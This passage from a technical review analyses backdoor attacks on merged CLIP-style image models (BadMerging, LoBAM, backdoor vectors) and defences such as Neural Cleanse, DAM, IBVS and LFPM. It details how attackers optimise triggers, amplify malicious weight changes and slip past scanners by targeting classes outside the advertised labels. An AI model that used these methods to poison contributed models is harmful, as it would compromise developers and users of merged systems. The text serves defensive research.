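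Zhang and colleagues also tested two other selections of honest tasks, where off-task success averaged 97.5% and 99.7%, compared with 98.89% for the default selection. The selection with the highest average has no car task. The invented tasks built around "Acura RL" gave almost the same rate as Cars196, so the classes surrounding the target matter little unless they closely resemble it. The choice of car matters more, since the rate was lower for the Acura Integra.

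The largest drop comes from a bigger encoder. These are the attack success rates on ViT-L/14, in per cent:

| Merging method | On-task | Off-task |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 94.53 | 88.35 |
| TIES | 99.97 | 86.9 |
| RegMean | 98.18 | 78.97 |
| AdaMerging | 99.21 | 88.21 |
| Surgery | 98.06 | 80.7 |

Under RegMean, the gap between the two attacks was 7.5 points on ViT-B/32 and 19 points on ViT-L/14. The gap may be wider because the larger merged model is better at classifying the images the off-task attacker needs to redirect, but this is a guess. Under task arithmetic, the merged ViT-L/14 model classifies 85% of ordinary car photographs correctly, compared with 65% for ViT-B/32. The evidence for an effect of model size is also a single comparison, because ViT-B/16, where the off-task rates were between 91.85% and 95.69%, has about as many parameters as ViT-B/32. Replacing CLIP with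 MetaCLIP, a later CLIP-style model, made little difference, with off-task rates between 87.78% and 98.54%.

An attacker who has to guess which classes will appear in the merge can make several guesses, because one contributed model can hold several backdoors, each with its own trigger and target class. Zhang and colleagues put 5, 10 and 15 backdoors into the same model, with targets from both the adversary task and the honest tasks. The average success rates were 98.78%, 97.02% and 96.5%, respectively, and the accuracy of the merge fell by no more than 0.25 points. An attacker could therefore target "stop sign" and fourteen other classes at once. But the averages combine on-task and off-task targets, so a few off-task backdoors could be weak even though the averages are high.

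### Accuracy on ordinary images

The off-task attack leaves the merged model's accuracy almost unchanged. With CIFAR100 as the adversary task, accuracy under task arithmetic averaged 76.51% across the six tasks for the clean merge and 76.55% for the backdoored one. Under the other four merging methods, the backdoored merge was 0.02 to 0.09 points lower. With ImageNet100 as the adversary task, the largest change in either direction was 0.15 points. For comparison, CLIP without fine-tuning averages 59.09% on the same six tasks as the CIFAR100 merges.

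No single task lost much accuracy. The largest drop was on EuroSAT under TIES, from 81.07% to 80.26%, a difference of 22 of the 2,700 test images. Accuracy on Cars196, the target task, rose slightly under three of the five methods.

### One car and one run

These figures are less precise than they look. The Cars196 test set has 8,041 images, so the choice of test images adds only about 0.2 percentage points of uncertainty to a rate of 96.28%. But the result also depends on the attacker's photographs, the random class names and the training run, and Zhang and colleagues report no standard deviations. They tested about a dozen target classes off-task, but their comparisons of adversary task, encoder and number of models all use "Acura RL" as the target.

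The attack's success rate differs by almost ten points across the three cars tested, more than it does between the best and worst merging methods. The results are good evidence that the attack usually works on ViT-B/32, but not that TIES (90.26%) is safer than AdaMerging (95.03%).

All of the models are modestly sized image classifiers, and the researchers add the patch digitally. The results may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Merge Hijacking* (2025), a paper on merged language models, reports that BadMerging had no success on Llama-3-8B.

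### LoBAM and attackers with less computing power

Zhang and colleagues let the attacker train every weight of the visual encoder, which is expensive for a large model. A cheaper technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a change to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights $W_0$ fixed and trains an update $BA$. If $W_0$ is $d \times k$, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is a small number such as 8. *LoBAM* tested BadMerging on ViT-L/14 with an attacker who has only enough compute for LoRA. The off-task success rate fell from 98.27% with full fine-tuning to 30.42% at rank 4, 35.30% at rank 8 and 41.86% at rank 16. The on-task success rate fell less, to between 46.78% and 58.62%.

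The likely cause is that LoRA changes the weights very little. The distance between the off-task attacker's model and the pre-trained one was 171.72 with full fine-tuning and between 3.68 and 9.15 with LoRA. The merging coefficient then shrinks this small change further.

The LoBAM attack compensates by enlarging the change before uploading it. The attacker trains two LoRA models on the adversary task, a malicious one with the BadMerging objective and an honest one, and uploads

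$$\theta_{\text{upload}} = \theta_{\text{benign}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{malicious}} - \theta_{\text{benign}}), \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

The paper writes $\lambda$ for $\gamma$, which is not the merging coefficient. The difference in brackets is meant to isolate the backdoor, because both models have learned the ordinary task. Subtracting the pre-trained weights gives the uploaded task vector, $\Delta\theta_{\text{benign}} + \gamma(\Delta\theta_{\text{malicious}} - \Delta\theta_{\text{benign}})$, where $\Delta\theta_{\text{benign}}$ is the task vector of the attacker's own honest model. With $\gamma = 4$ and a merging coefficient of 0.3, the honest part enters the merge at 0.3 times its size and the backdoor part at $4 \times 0.3 = 1.2$ times its size. This cancels the shrinkage that defeats ordinary backdoors, and the attacker doesn't need to know the exact coefficient. A search procedure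 picks $\gamma$, because too large a value would make the uploaded model look unusual.

With CIFAR100 as the adversary task, *LoBAM* reports success rates above 98% both on-task and off-task, compared with at most 57% for the next best attack under LoRA. The off-task target came from SUN397, which was much easier to attack than Cars196 in the 2024 results. *LoBAM* also reports that simply multiplying the malicious model by $\gamma$ instead worked badly. That comparison is weak because it scales all the weights, including the pre-trained ones, which would disrupt the network even without a backdoor. Scaling only the malicious task vector would have been a fairer test of whether subtracting the honest model helps.

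### The 2026 re-test

*From Parameters to Feature Space* tested both attacks in June 2026 to evaluate a defence. Its merges without a defence serve as a re-test, but not a fully independent one, because the BadMerging attack follows the official implementation and the car target is again "Acura RL". The default merge combines the same six tasks as in 2024, with CIFAR100 as the adversary task. The encoder is ViT-B/32 except where the table lists another. DELLA is a merging method that randomly drops changes to the weights, with small changes dropped more often.

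| Attack | Adversary task | Target task | Merging method | Attack success rate (%) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | CIFAR100 | Cars196 | Task arithmetic | 98.42 | 63.62 |
| BadMerging | CIFAR100 | Cars196 | Plain averaging | 96.39 | 58.28 |
| BadMerging | CIFAR100 | Cars196 | TIES | 99.68 | 59.43 |
| BadMerging | CIFAR100 | Cars196 | DELLA | 99.83 | 61.99 |
| BadMerging | CIFAR10 | Cars196 | Task arithmetic | 94.85 | 71.94 |
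| BadMerging | SVHN | CIFAR10 | Task arithmetic | 100 | 82.10 |
| BadMerging, ViT-L/14 | CIFAR100 | Cars196 | Task arithmetic | 85.01 | 64.98 |
| LoBAM | CIFAR100 | Cars196 | Task arithmetic | 86.12 | 58.36 |
| LoBAM | CIFAR10 | Cars196 | Task arithmetic | 92.66 | 65.43 |
| LoBAM | SVHN | CIFAR10 | Task arithmetic | 99.81 | 69.12 |

The success rates agree well with the earlier ones. BadMerging is again weaker on ViT-L/14 (85.01%, against 88.35% in 2024), and LoBAM also works on cars, though less reliably than on scenes. In the 2026 paper's test of a merge with two attackers, one targeting Cars196 and the other CIFAR10, both backdoors survived, with success rates of 89.46% and 94.34%.

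The re-test also measures the malicious model's accuracy before merging, a part of the utility goal that the 2024 accuracy tables leave out. An SVHN model trained by the attacker was 96.35% accurate, compared with 95.16% for an honest one in another merge. For CIFAR10, the malicious model was 95.57% accurate and the honest one 96.51%. Someone choosing models by advertised accuracy would have no reason to avoid the malicious ones.

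Among the merged models, however, the default merge averages 63.62%, about 13 points below its 2024 counterpart. The table compares the two backdoored merges on each task, in per cent.

| Task | Contributed model alone, 2026 | Merged model, 2026 | Merged model, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 83.56 | 68.03 | 75.18 |
| Cars196 | 64.05 | 58.11 | 64.89 |
| SUN397 | 71.53 | 65.03 | 65.74 |
| EuroSAT | 97.83 | 62.16 | 88.74 |
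| GTSRB | 94.27 | 43.05 | 75.45 |
| Pets | 88.11 | 85.39 | 89.32 |

The 2026 paper does not explain the shortfall, but short training may be the cause. It fine-tuned each model for five passes through its dataset, which is roughly 320 steps for Cars196, with about 8,100 training images and 128 images per step. Ilharco and colleagues, whose settings Zhang and colleagues adopted, trained every model for 2,000 steps regardless of dataset size. The 2026 paper's car model is slightly less accurate on its own than the whole 2024 merge is on cars.

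Weak specialists explain only part of the gap, because the EuroSAT and GTSRB models were good on their own and account for about three quarters of it. Short training also produces short task vectors, which leave the merged model close to its starting point when the coefficient is small. Plain averaging, which multiplies each of the six task vectors by one sixth, gave 58.28%, no better than the 59.09% that Zhang and colleagues measured for CLIP without fine-tuning. The 2026 paper omits the coefficient for task arithmetic, so readers cannot check how much of the gap it explains.

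The attacker's model may also have done some of the damage. The 2026 paper reports no merge without an attacker, but it includes a second merge that differs only in the malicious model, which was trained with a modified attack. Accuracy on cars fell from 58.11% to 53.04% and on EuroSAT from 62.16% to 56.33%, while accuracy on CIFAR100 rose from 68.03% to 79.69%. In the 2024 experiments, replacing an honest model with a malicious one never lowered accuracy on any task by much more than a point. The attacker's model thus seems to have an unusually large influence on the 2026 merges. Measuring training length in passes through the data instead of steps would have this effect, because five passes through CIFAR100's 50,000 images take about 1,950 steps, six times as many as the honest car model received.

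If so, the re-test was easier for the attacker than the original experiment, because the honest car model, whose influence the off-task attack has to overcome, was under-trained and the attacker's model was not. The 98.42% is therefore good evidence that the attack can be reproduced but no evidence that it has become stronger. Part of that figure does not depend on the attacker's model, since the same trigger fooled the honest car model on its own 79.31% of the time. The re-test also cannot confirm that the attack goes unnoticed, because the LoBAM merge averages 58.36%, slightly less than CLIP without fine-tuning, and a developer who measured that would have no reason to deploy it.

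## How much of the effect comes from the trigger alone, and how far does it spread?

The patch that an off-task attacker optimises could do harm even without the malicious model. Zhang and colleagues optimise their universal trigger by following a 2017 paper by Brown and colleagues on adversarial patches, which are image patches that fool a model nobody has tampered with. Part of the success that Zhang and colleagues measure may therefore come from the patch alone rather than from a backdoor.

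### The trigger without the malicious weights

In 2024 Zhang and colleagues also tested the two halves of the attack separately in the off-task setting, using either the optimised trigger without backdoor training or the feature-interpolation loss without an optimised trigger. The table shows the attack success rates for "Acura RL" in per cent.

| Variant | Adversary task | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean | AdaMerging | Surgery |
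|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger only | CIFAR100 | 48.35 | 54.53 | 57.46 | 37.21 | 29.43 |
| Loss only | CIFAR100 | 6.58 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.75 | 0.32 |
| Both | CIFAR100 | 96.28 | 90.26 | 89.21 | 95.03 | 90.75 |
| Trigger only | ImageNet100 | 52.98 | 53.38 | 54.75 | 43.75 | 15.05 |
| Loss only | ImageNet100 | 5.36 | 2.23 | 0.85 | 3.27 | 0.29 |
| Both | ImageNet100 | 99.78 | 97.81 | 95.8 | 98.14 | 92.32 |

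The trigger alone reaches a 48.35% attack success rate under task arithmetic, far above chance. At that rate, an attacker needs only a few attempts, and there is no tampered model to find. Zhang and colleagues again conclude that neither variant works, but that is a fair description only of the loss-only variant.

The trigger's share of the full effect depends on the merging method. Under RegMean with CIFAR100, the trigger alone achieves almost two thirds of the full attack's success rate. Under Surgery with ImageNet100 it achieves about a sixth, and the malicious weights add the remaining 77 points. The trigger and the malicious weights also achieve more together than the sum of their separate rates. Under task arithmetic with CIFAR100, that sum is 55%, 41 points below the full attack. The malicious weights therefore mostly amplify a patch that is already effective, making one that works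 on half the images work on nearly all of them. They do almost nothing for an arbitrary patch.

### Why the trigger alone does better off-task

Without backdoor training, the trigger works better off-task (48.35%) than on-task (18.2%) under task arithmetic, although the on-task attacker knows much more about the target task. When only the five honest models are merged, the trigger works better on-task (96.44%) than off-task (61.08%).

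The reversal probably occurs because the attacker's slot holds a clean CIFAR100 model. In an on-task attack, that model is the specialist that stops the trigger from working on most images. In an off-task attack on cars, it matters little, and the car specialist was already in the merge. Adding the CIFAR100 model lowers the on-task trigger's success rate by 46 to 78 points, depending on the merging method, but the off-task trigger's by only 6 to 13. This explanation is an inference from the published figures, since Zhang and colleagues do not discuss the reversal.

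Part of the gap between off-task and on-task success also remains unexplained. Both tests end with the same six clean models, including one specialist for each target task. The off-task patch is larger, which probably helps. The CIFAR100 specialist also seems far less vulnerable to its trigger than the car specialist. The on-task trigger succeeded on 0.45% of images with the CIFAR100 model alone, while the off-task trigger succeeded on 79.31% with the car model alone in the 2026 re-test. Under TIES the gap nearly disappears, at 54.53% off-task and 52.27% on-task.

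The distinction between patch and backdoor also affects a benign use that Zhang and colleagues propose. They suggest that a model's owner could plant such a backdoor as a watermark and later check whether somebody's merged model contains the owner's work. This works only if the trigger fails on merges without the owner's model. But the on-task trigger succeeds on 96.44% of images in an honest merge that contains no CIFAR100 model, and on 98.14% when the backdoored model is present, so an owner who saw a rate of 97% could not tell the two apart. The off-task trigger separates the cases better, at 61.08% and 96.28%, but the owner would still need to know the trigger's success rate on a clean merge.

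### Inherent and injected triggers

*Backdoor Vectors* (October 2025) calls the two kinds of trigger inherent and injected. The attacker optimises an inherent trigger against the pre-trained model, so that it exploits a weakness that existed before any fine-tuning. An injected trigger is a fixed pattern, such as a white square, that works only because somebody trained a model to respond to it. By this definition, the BadMerging trigger is inherent and the BadNets patch is injected.

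The 2025 experiments tested both injected and inherent triggers on merges made entirely of clean models. Injected triggers had no effect, as expected, since no model in the merge had learned to respond to them. This control rules out the possibility that any patch in the corner of an image would produce the target class. Inherent triggers still worked, though adding more models weakened them when all the models were for the same task, but not when the models were for different tasks. The paper's explanation is that the task vectors of different tasks are nearly orthogonal, so they interfere little with the trigger.

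These results are only indirect evidence about off-task attacks, because *Backdoor Vectors* focuses on single-task merges and measures success only on the attacker's own task, even when the merged models are for different tasks. The finding for different tasks is also hard to reconcile with the 18.2% that Zhang and colleagues measured on-task, if the clean merges included a model for the adversary task. The difference may come from the smaller merging coefficient in the 2025 comparison of six-model merges (0.2, compared with 0.3 in 2024), which would have given a clean specialist less influence on the result.

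### What the malicious weight changes have in common

The paper's title refers to the weight change that an attack adds to a model. A backdoor vector is the difference between two models fine-tuned on the same task, one with the backdoor and one without:

$$BV = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

LoBAM enlarges the same difference before uploading a model. In the 2025 experiments, adding larger multiples of this difference vector to a clean model raised the attack success rate steeply while accuracy on ordinary images stayed level. The vector isolates the backdoor reasonably well, so researchers can compare attacks by comparing their vectors. The table gives the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors on three datasets.

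| Pairs compared | CIFAR100 | ImageNet100 | TinyImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task vectors for the same task | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| A BadMerging vector and a BadNets vector | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The BadMerging vectors resemble one another more than ordinary task vectors for the same task do. According to *Backdoor Vectors*, inherent triggers exploit the same weaknesses of the pre-trained model, so training on them changes the weights in similar ways.

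The absolute cosine similarities in the table need careful interpretation because some of the vectors may share a model. The paper's method for strengthening an attack subtracts several clean models from one backdoored model, so the resulting vectors share a term. Suppose the weights of the backdoored model $b$ and two clean models $c_1$ and $c_2$ differ only by independent random amounts of equal length $\sigma$. Then $b - c_1$ and $b - c_2$ have an inner product of about $\sigma^2$ and squared lengths of about $2\sigma^2$, so their cosine similarity is about 0.5 even without a backdoor. If the pairs in the table share a model in this way, the baseline is closer to 0.5 than to 0. The differences between rows are more informative, particularly the finding that a BadMerging vector resembles a BadNets vector more than two BadNets vectors resemble each other.

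In a second test, which did not rely on cosines, adding one attack's backdoor vector to a model that already contained another's raised the success rate of the existing backdoor. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in their random seed or the position of the patch, and weaker when they differed in target class or task. The change therefore seems to consist of a shared, general sensitivity to patches and a smaller part that steers the image towards a particular class. One defence uses this overlap by subtracting a backdoor vector from the merge.

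### Is open access to the pre-trained model the root weakness?

*Backdoor Vectors* traces the threat to every contributor's access to the full weights of the pre-trained model. An attacker can use those weights to search for a patch that works, and merging carries the weakness into the final model because every contribution starts from the same weights. Withholding the weights would end open merging, since honest contributors need them too.

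The off-task figures support this in part. A patch optimised on the pre-trained model alone redirects about half of the car photographs in a merge of clean models. But the other half of the effect requires malicious weights, and other results in the same paper show that an attacker can succeed without an inherent trigger. The paper's sparse backdoor vector adds up several backdoor vectors and keeps only the weights that have the same sign in all of them. In merges of six models for different tasks, with CIFAR100 as the adversary task, a plain BadNets backdoor had a success rate of 2.04%, and its sparse version reached 100%. Keeping the same number of weights at random gave 18.5%, so the matching signs matter. Average accuracy fell by about 1.3 points, a larger drop than BadMerging causes but still easy to overlook.

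That attack never optimised a patch against the pre-trained model. Keeping the pre-trained weights secret would therefore remove the easiest way to make a working trigger, but a backdoor could still survive merging. The experiment was on-task, and nobody has published a working off-task version with an injected trigger.

### Effects on tasks that nobody targeted

The patch also disturbs tasks that the attacker did not choose. *From Parameters to Feature Space* measures this by adding the trigger for one target task to images from the other tasks and counting how often the model's answer changes:

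$$\text{ASR}(N) = P\big(f(x) \neq f(x \oplus t)\big)$$

This measure counts any change in the answer, even from a wrong one to the right one. Despite its name, it is not an attack success rate in the usual sense, because the other tasks' lists do not contain "Acura RL".

The table shows the percentage of answers that the "Acura RL" trigger changed in the default merge. The last column is for a merge where the attacker trained with a modified loss designed to evade the paper's defence.

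| Task | Individual model | Merged model | Merged model, modified attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (adversary task) | 75.18 | 69.12 | 90.08 |
| SUN397 | 56.37 | 78.26 | 94.23 |
| EuroSAT | 30.61 | 50.40 | 89.66 |
| GTSRB | 49.46 | 91.57 | 95.10 |
| Pets | 42.60 | 58.87 | 66.55 |

The 2026 paper does not define "individual", but the accuracies in that row are those of specialists, so each figure most likely comes from a model fine-tuned on one task. Changing the attack altered only the CIFAR100 figures in that row, so the other models, including the car model, must be clean, and the trigger was apparently the same in both attacks. The trigger alone makes the car model answer "Acura RL" for 79.31% of images, so it acts as an adversarial patch.

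The patch probably works on the clean car model because the attacker optimised it on the weights from which that model started, and a short fine-tuning did not change them enough to remove the weakness. The result also fits the suspicion that the 2026 car model was under-trained, since at full strength it resisted the trigger less than the 2024 merge, which contained only 0.3 times its car task vector. But distance from the pre-trained weights cannot be the whole explanation. In the same paper's LoBAM experiments, the contributors used LoRA, which usually changes the weights much less, yet the trigger succeeded on only 54.33% of images with the car model alone. The LoBAM trigger may have been a different one.

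The paper reports that an average of 55.58% of answers changed in the individual models and 69.64% after merging, and attributes the rise to leakage of the backdoor across tasks. However, the figures for the separate tasks average 50.84%, not 55.58%. Using 98.85% for CIFAR100, the value for the modified attack, gives the reported average, so the two CIFAR100 values were probably mixed up. On the four tasks with honest individual models, the average rises from 44.8% to 69.8%.

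Merging itself may cause some of this rise. A merged model is less accurate than the specialists and presumably has smaller margins between its class scores, so a small disturbance can change more answers. GTSRB, where accuracy fell from 94.27% to 43.05%, also had the largest increase in changed answers. At most 43.05% of the sign images could go from a right answer to a wrong one, so at least 48.5% were already misclassified before the patch changed their label. Applying the same trigger to a merge without an attacker would separate the effect of merging from that of the attack, but the paper reports no such merge.

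The modified attack provides some of the missing evidence, because the two merges apparently differ only in the malicious contribution. On SUN397 they are almost equally accurate, at 65.03% and 64.43%, but the trigger changes 78.26% of the answers in one and 94.23% in the other. The malicious weights therefore affect a task that nobody targeted. This is to be expected, because nothing in the backdoor training limits the response to cars.

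The strongest case in the 2026 paper is a merge with SVHN as the adversary task, CIFAR10 as the target task and "automobile" as the target class. The trigger changed 32.29% of the answers on non-target tasks in the individual models and 88.09% after merging. Low accuracy is a poor explanation, because the merged model still averaged 82.10% accuracy on ordinary images. One of the other tasks was STL-10, which also has a car class, so some of the changed answers may be successful redirections to that class.

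The published figures don't show which wrong answers the model gives on the remaining tasks. The frozen text vectors suggest that it would assign patched images to the class whose name is closest to the target's, perhaps "parking lot" in a list of scenes. A single patch would then give the attacker a predictable wrong answer in every task of the merge, whereas if the answers are spread across many classes, the patch only makes the model unreliable. Counting the new answers by class would show which happens.

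## What can someone who merges models do about it?

A developer can inspect contributed models before the merge, combine the weights more safely, or repair the merged model afterwards. The standard inspection tools did not detect the off-task attack in the 2024 tests. A repair method from June 2026 nearly eliminated the attack but reduced accuracy somewhat, according to the paper that proposes the method.

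### The label list hides the target class

Many backdoor scanners measure how easily a small patch can push images into each of a model's classes. The attacker in the running example advertises a CIFAR100 model, so a developer would naturally scan it with CIFAR100's 100 class names. The backdoor's target class, "Acura RL", is not among them, so the scan never tests it. The same scan would test an on-task backdoor's target class, because that class is on the advertised list.

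A CLIP-style model accepts any list of class names, so a scan can include classes from outside the model's own task. But someone inspecting a CIFAR100 model has no particular reason to try 196 car classes. After the merge, the developer knows every task's class list, a total of 783 names in the default merge of six tasks. Scanning the merged model with all of them would cover the classes that a single-task scan leaves out, but it would require a separate search for each name.

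The trigger may also be detectable through the advertised labels. In the 2026 re-test, it changed 75.18% of the malicious model's own CIFAR100 answers. An image whose features the attacker has moved towards "Acura RL" still gets a CIFAR100 label, perhaps "pickup truck", and a scan might find that class unusually easy to reach. But the same trigger also changed 56.37% of an honest scene model's answers, so general sensitivity to patches does not identify the attacker.

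### What the standard defences found

Zhang and colleagues gave the scanners the target task's labels, which a real inspector might not think of using, and the scanners still found nothing.

Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends clean images to each class and records its size $n_i$. A class with a backdoor should need a much smaller patch than the others. The anomaly index compares each size with the median size $\tilde n$:

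$$\text{index}_i = \frac{|n_i - \tilde n|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{median}_j\,|n_j - \tilde n|}$$

An index above 2 for an unusually small patch counts as a sign of a backdoor. The off-task tests gave 0.89 and 1.78.

MM-BD needs no images. For each class, it searches for an input that gives the class the largest possible lead over the next-highest class, because backdoor training tends to inflate that lead for the target class. It then calculates how likely the largest lead would be in a clean model and raises an alarm if the p-value is below 0.05. For off-task backdoors, the p-values were 0.71 and 0.42, so it raised no alarm.

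Scale-Up checks incoming images while the model is in use by multiplying their pixel values by several factors and checking whether the prediction changes. Ordinary images tend to change class, while images with a trigger tend to stay in the target class. In the off-task tests, Scale-Up missed 49% and 27% of the images with the trigger. An attacker who could keep submitting images would therefore get one through after two to four attempts on average, unless somebody reacted to the alarms.

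Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then briefly trains the model on clean data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the existing defences stops BadMerging.

A plausible reason that Neural Cleanse fails is that it relies on small, effective patches being rare in clean models, yet an inherent trigger redirects about half of the car photographs even in a merge of clean models. If many classes have such patches, the target class will not stand out. Fine-pruning may fail for a related reason, since a weakness that was present before fine-tuning need not depend on neurons that are inactive on clean images.

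### Merging as a cure

Merging weakens ordinary backdoors, so it can also serve as a defence. In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora and colleagues proposed averaging the weights of several models for the same task, some of which may contain backdoors. According to *Backdoor Vectors*, they observed that even merging several backdoored models can sometimes cancel the backdoors.

*Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* tested averaging against TrojViT, an attack on single vision models that does not account for merging. In a merge of six tasks with two backdoored models, the attack success rate after plain averaging was 53.82% on average. Adding one clean model for each of the two affected tasks lowered it to 29.51%. The rate for the individual clean specialists was 24.78%, so the extra models removed most of the excess over that baseline.

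BadMerging is a much harder case because the attacker trains for small coefficients. Suppose a developer finds a clean CIFAR100 model, averages it with the malicious one and uses the result in a merge by task arithmetic. The attacker's coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The training range in the 2024 paper starts at 0.1 and so includes this value, but *From Parameters to Feature Space* followed the official implementation and used a range of 0.2 to 1, which does not. Averaging might therefore weaken the backdoor. Even if it removed the malicious weights entirely, the trigger would still work on roughly half of the car photographs. *Backdoor Vectors* similarly objects that attackers can build backdoors that survive averaging by using inherent triggers or combining several backdoor vectors into one. The published tests of averaging do not include an off-task attack.

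### Masking the weights that look unsafe

The same safety-aware subspace paper proposes Defense-Aware Merging (DAM), which removes suspicious changes while it merges. It learns a mask $m$ with one number between 0 and 1 for every weight and applies it to all the task vectors:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i \lambda_i \,(m \odot \Delta\theta_i)$$

Where the mask is 0, the merged model keeps the pre-trained weight. The paper describes two masks, one against interference between tasks and one against backdoors, but its implementation uses a single mask with two training goals.

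Training repeats three steps on unlabelled images from every task. DAM first adjusts the merging coefficients to make the merged model's predictions more confident. For each task, it then searches for a perturbation that imitates an unknown trigger. Finally, it updates the mask to make the predictions confident on both the ordinary and the perturbed images.

In the published algorithm, the perturbation search and the mask training both minimise entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. Entropy is low whenever the model is confident, even when it confidently chooses the attacker's class. The formula doesn't penalise wrong answers, so it is unclear why the mask should remove a backdoor.

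The gains are modest. With two of the six models backdoored by TrojViT, the average attack success rate fell from 37.66% under the most accurate ordinary merging method to 35.77% under DAM, while accuracy fell from 85.93% to 85.23%. On EuroSAT, one of the two backdoored tasks, the attack still succeeded 85.56% of the time under DAM. With four backdoored models, the average success rate fell more, from 44.83% to 36.06%.

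The paper also reports that backdoors pass from one contributor's task to another, which it calls backdoor transfer. Its main example is SVHN, a dataset of house numbers whose contributor is honest. The trigger succeeds on 36.24% of house numbers with the clean SVHN model alone and on 73.12% after merging by task arithmetic. Much of this rise may come from lost accuracy, because task arithmetic also lowers SVHN accuracy from 96.30% to 67.76%. With layer-wise AdaMerging, accuracy stays at 92.49% and the trigger succeeds on only 38.21%.

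The merge with four backdoored models, one of them for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gives stronger evidence of transfer. Under the best ordinary method, accuracy on SVHN hardly changed when the two extra backdoored models were added (from 93.00% to 92.79%), but the backdoor's success rate rose from 44.74% to 68.57%. MNIST and SVHN have the same ten digits as classes, and therefore the same text vectors, so a backdoor that pushes handwritten digits towards one of those vectors would be expected to affect house numbers too. DAM reduced the success rate to 57.64% in this merge, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary method in the merge with two backdoored models (47.13% against 44.74%).

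DAM's test against BadMerging provides little evidence about off-task attacks. Adding BadMerging to the two merges raised the average success rate only from 35.77% to 36.35% in one and from 36.06% to 37.11% in the other. The paper gives only averages over the six tasks, with no separate figure for the class that BadMerging targeted, and does not state whether the attack was on-task or off-task.

### Subtracting a backdoor vector

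*Backdoor Vectors* proposes Injection BV Subtraction (IBVS). Nobody knows the attacker's backdoor vector, so the defender makes one. They train one model to respond to a simple trigger of their own, such as a white square, train a second model without it, and subtract the difference between the two from the merge:

$$\Delta\theta'_{\text{merged}} = \Delta\theta_{\text{merged}} - \mu\,(\Delta\theta_{\text{square}} - \Delta\theta_{\text{clean}})$$

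Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the subtraction. The method relies on different backdoors changing the weights in similar ways.

In the paper's merges of ten models for the same task, with $\mu = 0.5$, subtraction reduced BadMerging's success rate from 27.29% to 11.10% on CIFAR100 and from 84.01% to 50.74% on ImageNet100. Accuracy fell by about 0.7 points. Against an attacker who had combined four backdoor vectors, the success rate fell from 91.95% to 64.91% on CIFAR100, but only from 99.93% to 99.09% on ImageNet100. The paper calls IBVS a simple baseline.

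*From Parameters to Feature Space* tested its own version of IBVS on off-task backdoors, using ImageNet as the training data and a tuned strength of 2.0. The subtraction lowered the attack's success rate from 98.42% to 64.18%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 63.62% to 42.85%. On the larger ViT-L/14, it raised the success rate from 85.01% to 90.26%.

Geometry helps explain the large loss of accuracy. Suppose the attacker's change to the merge has length 0.3 and a cosine of 0.5 with the defender's vector. To cancel this change, the defender must subtract a vector of length 0.6, because only half of that length lies along the attacker's direction. This leaves a sideways change of length $0.6 \times \sqrt{1 - 0.5^2} \approx 0.52$, which is larger than the change the defender removed. If the directions of two backdoors agree less in the off-task case, the sideways change is larger still.

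IBVS did better against LoBAM, reducing its success rate from 86.12% to 8.56%, but average accuracy again fell by about 20 points, to 38.77%.

### Training an anti-backdoor model

Linear Feature Path Minimization (LFPM), the main proposal of *From Parameters to Feature Space*, treats the defence as one more task. The defender trains an "anti-backdoor" model with weights $\theta_{\text{anti}}$ and blends it into the suspicious merge:

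$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{merged}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{anti}}$$

The paper uses $\alpha = 0.5$ against BadMerging. The training images are 10,000 labelled photographs from ImageNet, so the defender doesn't need images from the merged tasks or need to know the target class.

**Stage 1** builds a stand-in for the unknown trigger. The merged model represents each image as 512 numbers. LFPM looks for a 16-dimensional part of this space that contributes little to correct classification. The defender then learns a visual prompt, ten vectors that enter the encoder together with the image. The prompt should shift the 16-dimensional part of the merged model's features by a large amount, and in a similar way for all images, as a backdoor trigger would. It should also leave the pre-trained model's features outside that part nearly unchanged, so that each image keeps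 its meaning.

**Stage 2** trains the anti-backdoor model to ignore this kind of disturbance. The model starts from the pre-trained weights, learns to classify images with and without the prompt, and is then merged with the suspicious model so that it acquires some of the other tasks' abilities. At every later step the defender searches for the small change to the prompt that does the most damage, producing a disturbed image $x''$ with the correct label $y$. The loss then mixes the features of the two models:

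$$\mathcal{L}\big[\,h\big((1-t)\,V_{\text{merged}}(x'') + t\,V_{\text{anti}}(x'')\big),\; y\,\big]$$

where $h$ turns a feature into class scores and $t$ takes values between 0.9 and 1. This is BadMerging's feature-interpolation loss used in the opposite direction, with the correct class in place of the target class.

LFPM relies on features mixing almost linearly when weights are mixed linearly. In the paper's measurements, this holds after the second stage only for $\alpha$ between about 0.6 and 1. The blend used against BadMerging has $\alpha = 0.5$, so the theory does not fully explain why it works, and the evidence for LFPM comes from the experiments.

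In the default test, LFPM cut the attack's success rate on "Acura RL" from 98.42% to 0.49%, about what random guessing among 196 cars would give. It also cut the share of answers that the trigger changed in the other tasks from 69.64% to 9.85%. Removing the attacker's weights would not be enough to achieve this, since the trigger worked on 79.31% of images with the honest car model alone. LFPM also repairs much of the weakness that the pre-trained model had from the start.

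Average accuracy fell from 63.62% to 58.67%. Nearly all of the loss was on EuroSAT, which dropped from 62.16% to 45.66%, and GTSRB, which dropped from 43.05% to 33.28%. CIFAR100, SUN397 and Pets were almost unchanged. The repaired merge is about as accurate on average as CLIP without fine-tuning, partly because the 2026 merge was already weak. In a more accurate merge, with SVHN as the adversary task and CIFAR10 as the target task, accuracy fell only from 82.10% to 80.73%, while the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 10.40%, about the chance level for ten classes.

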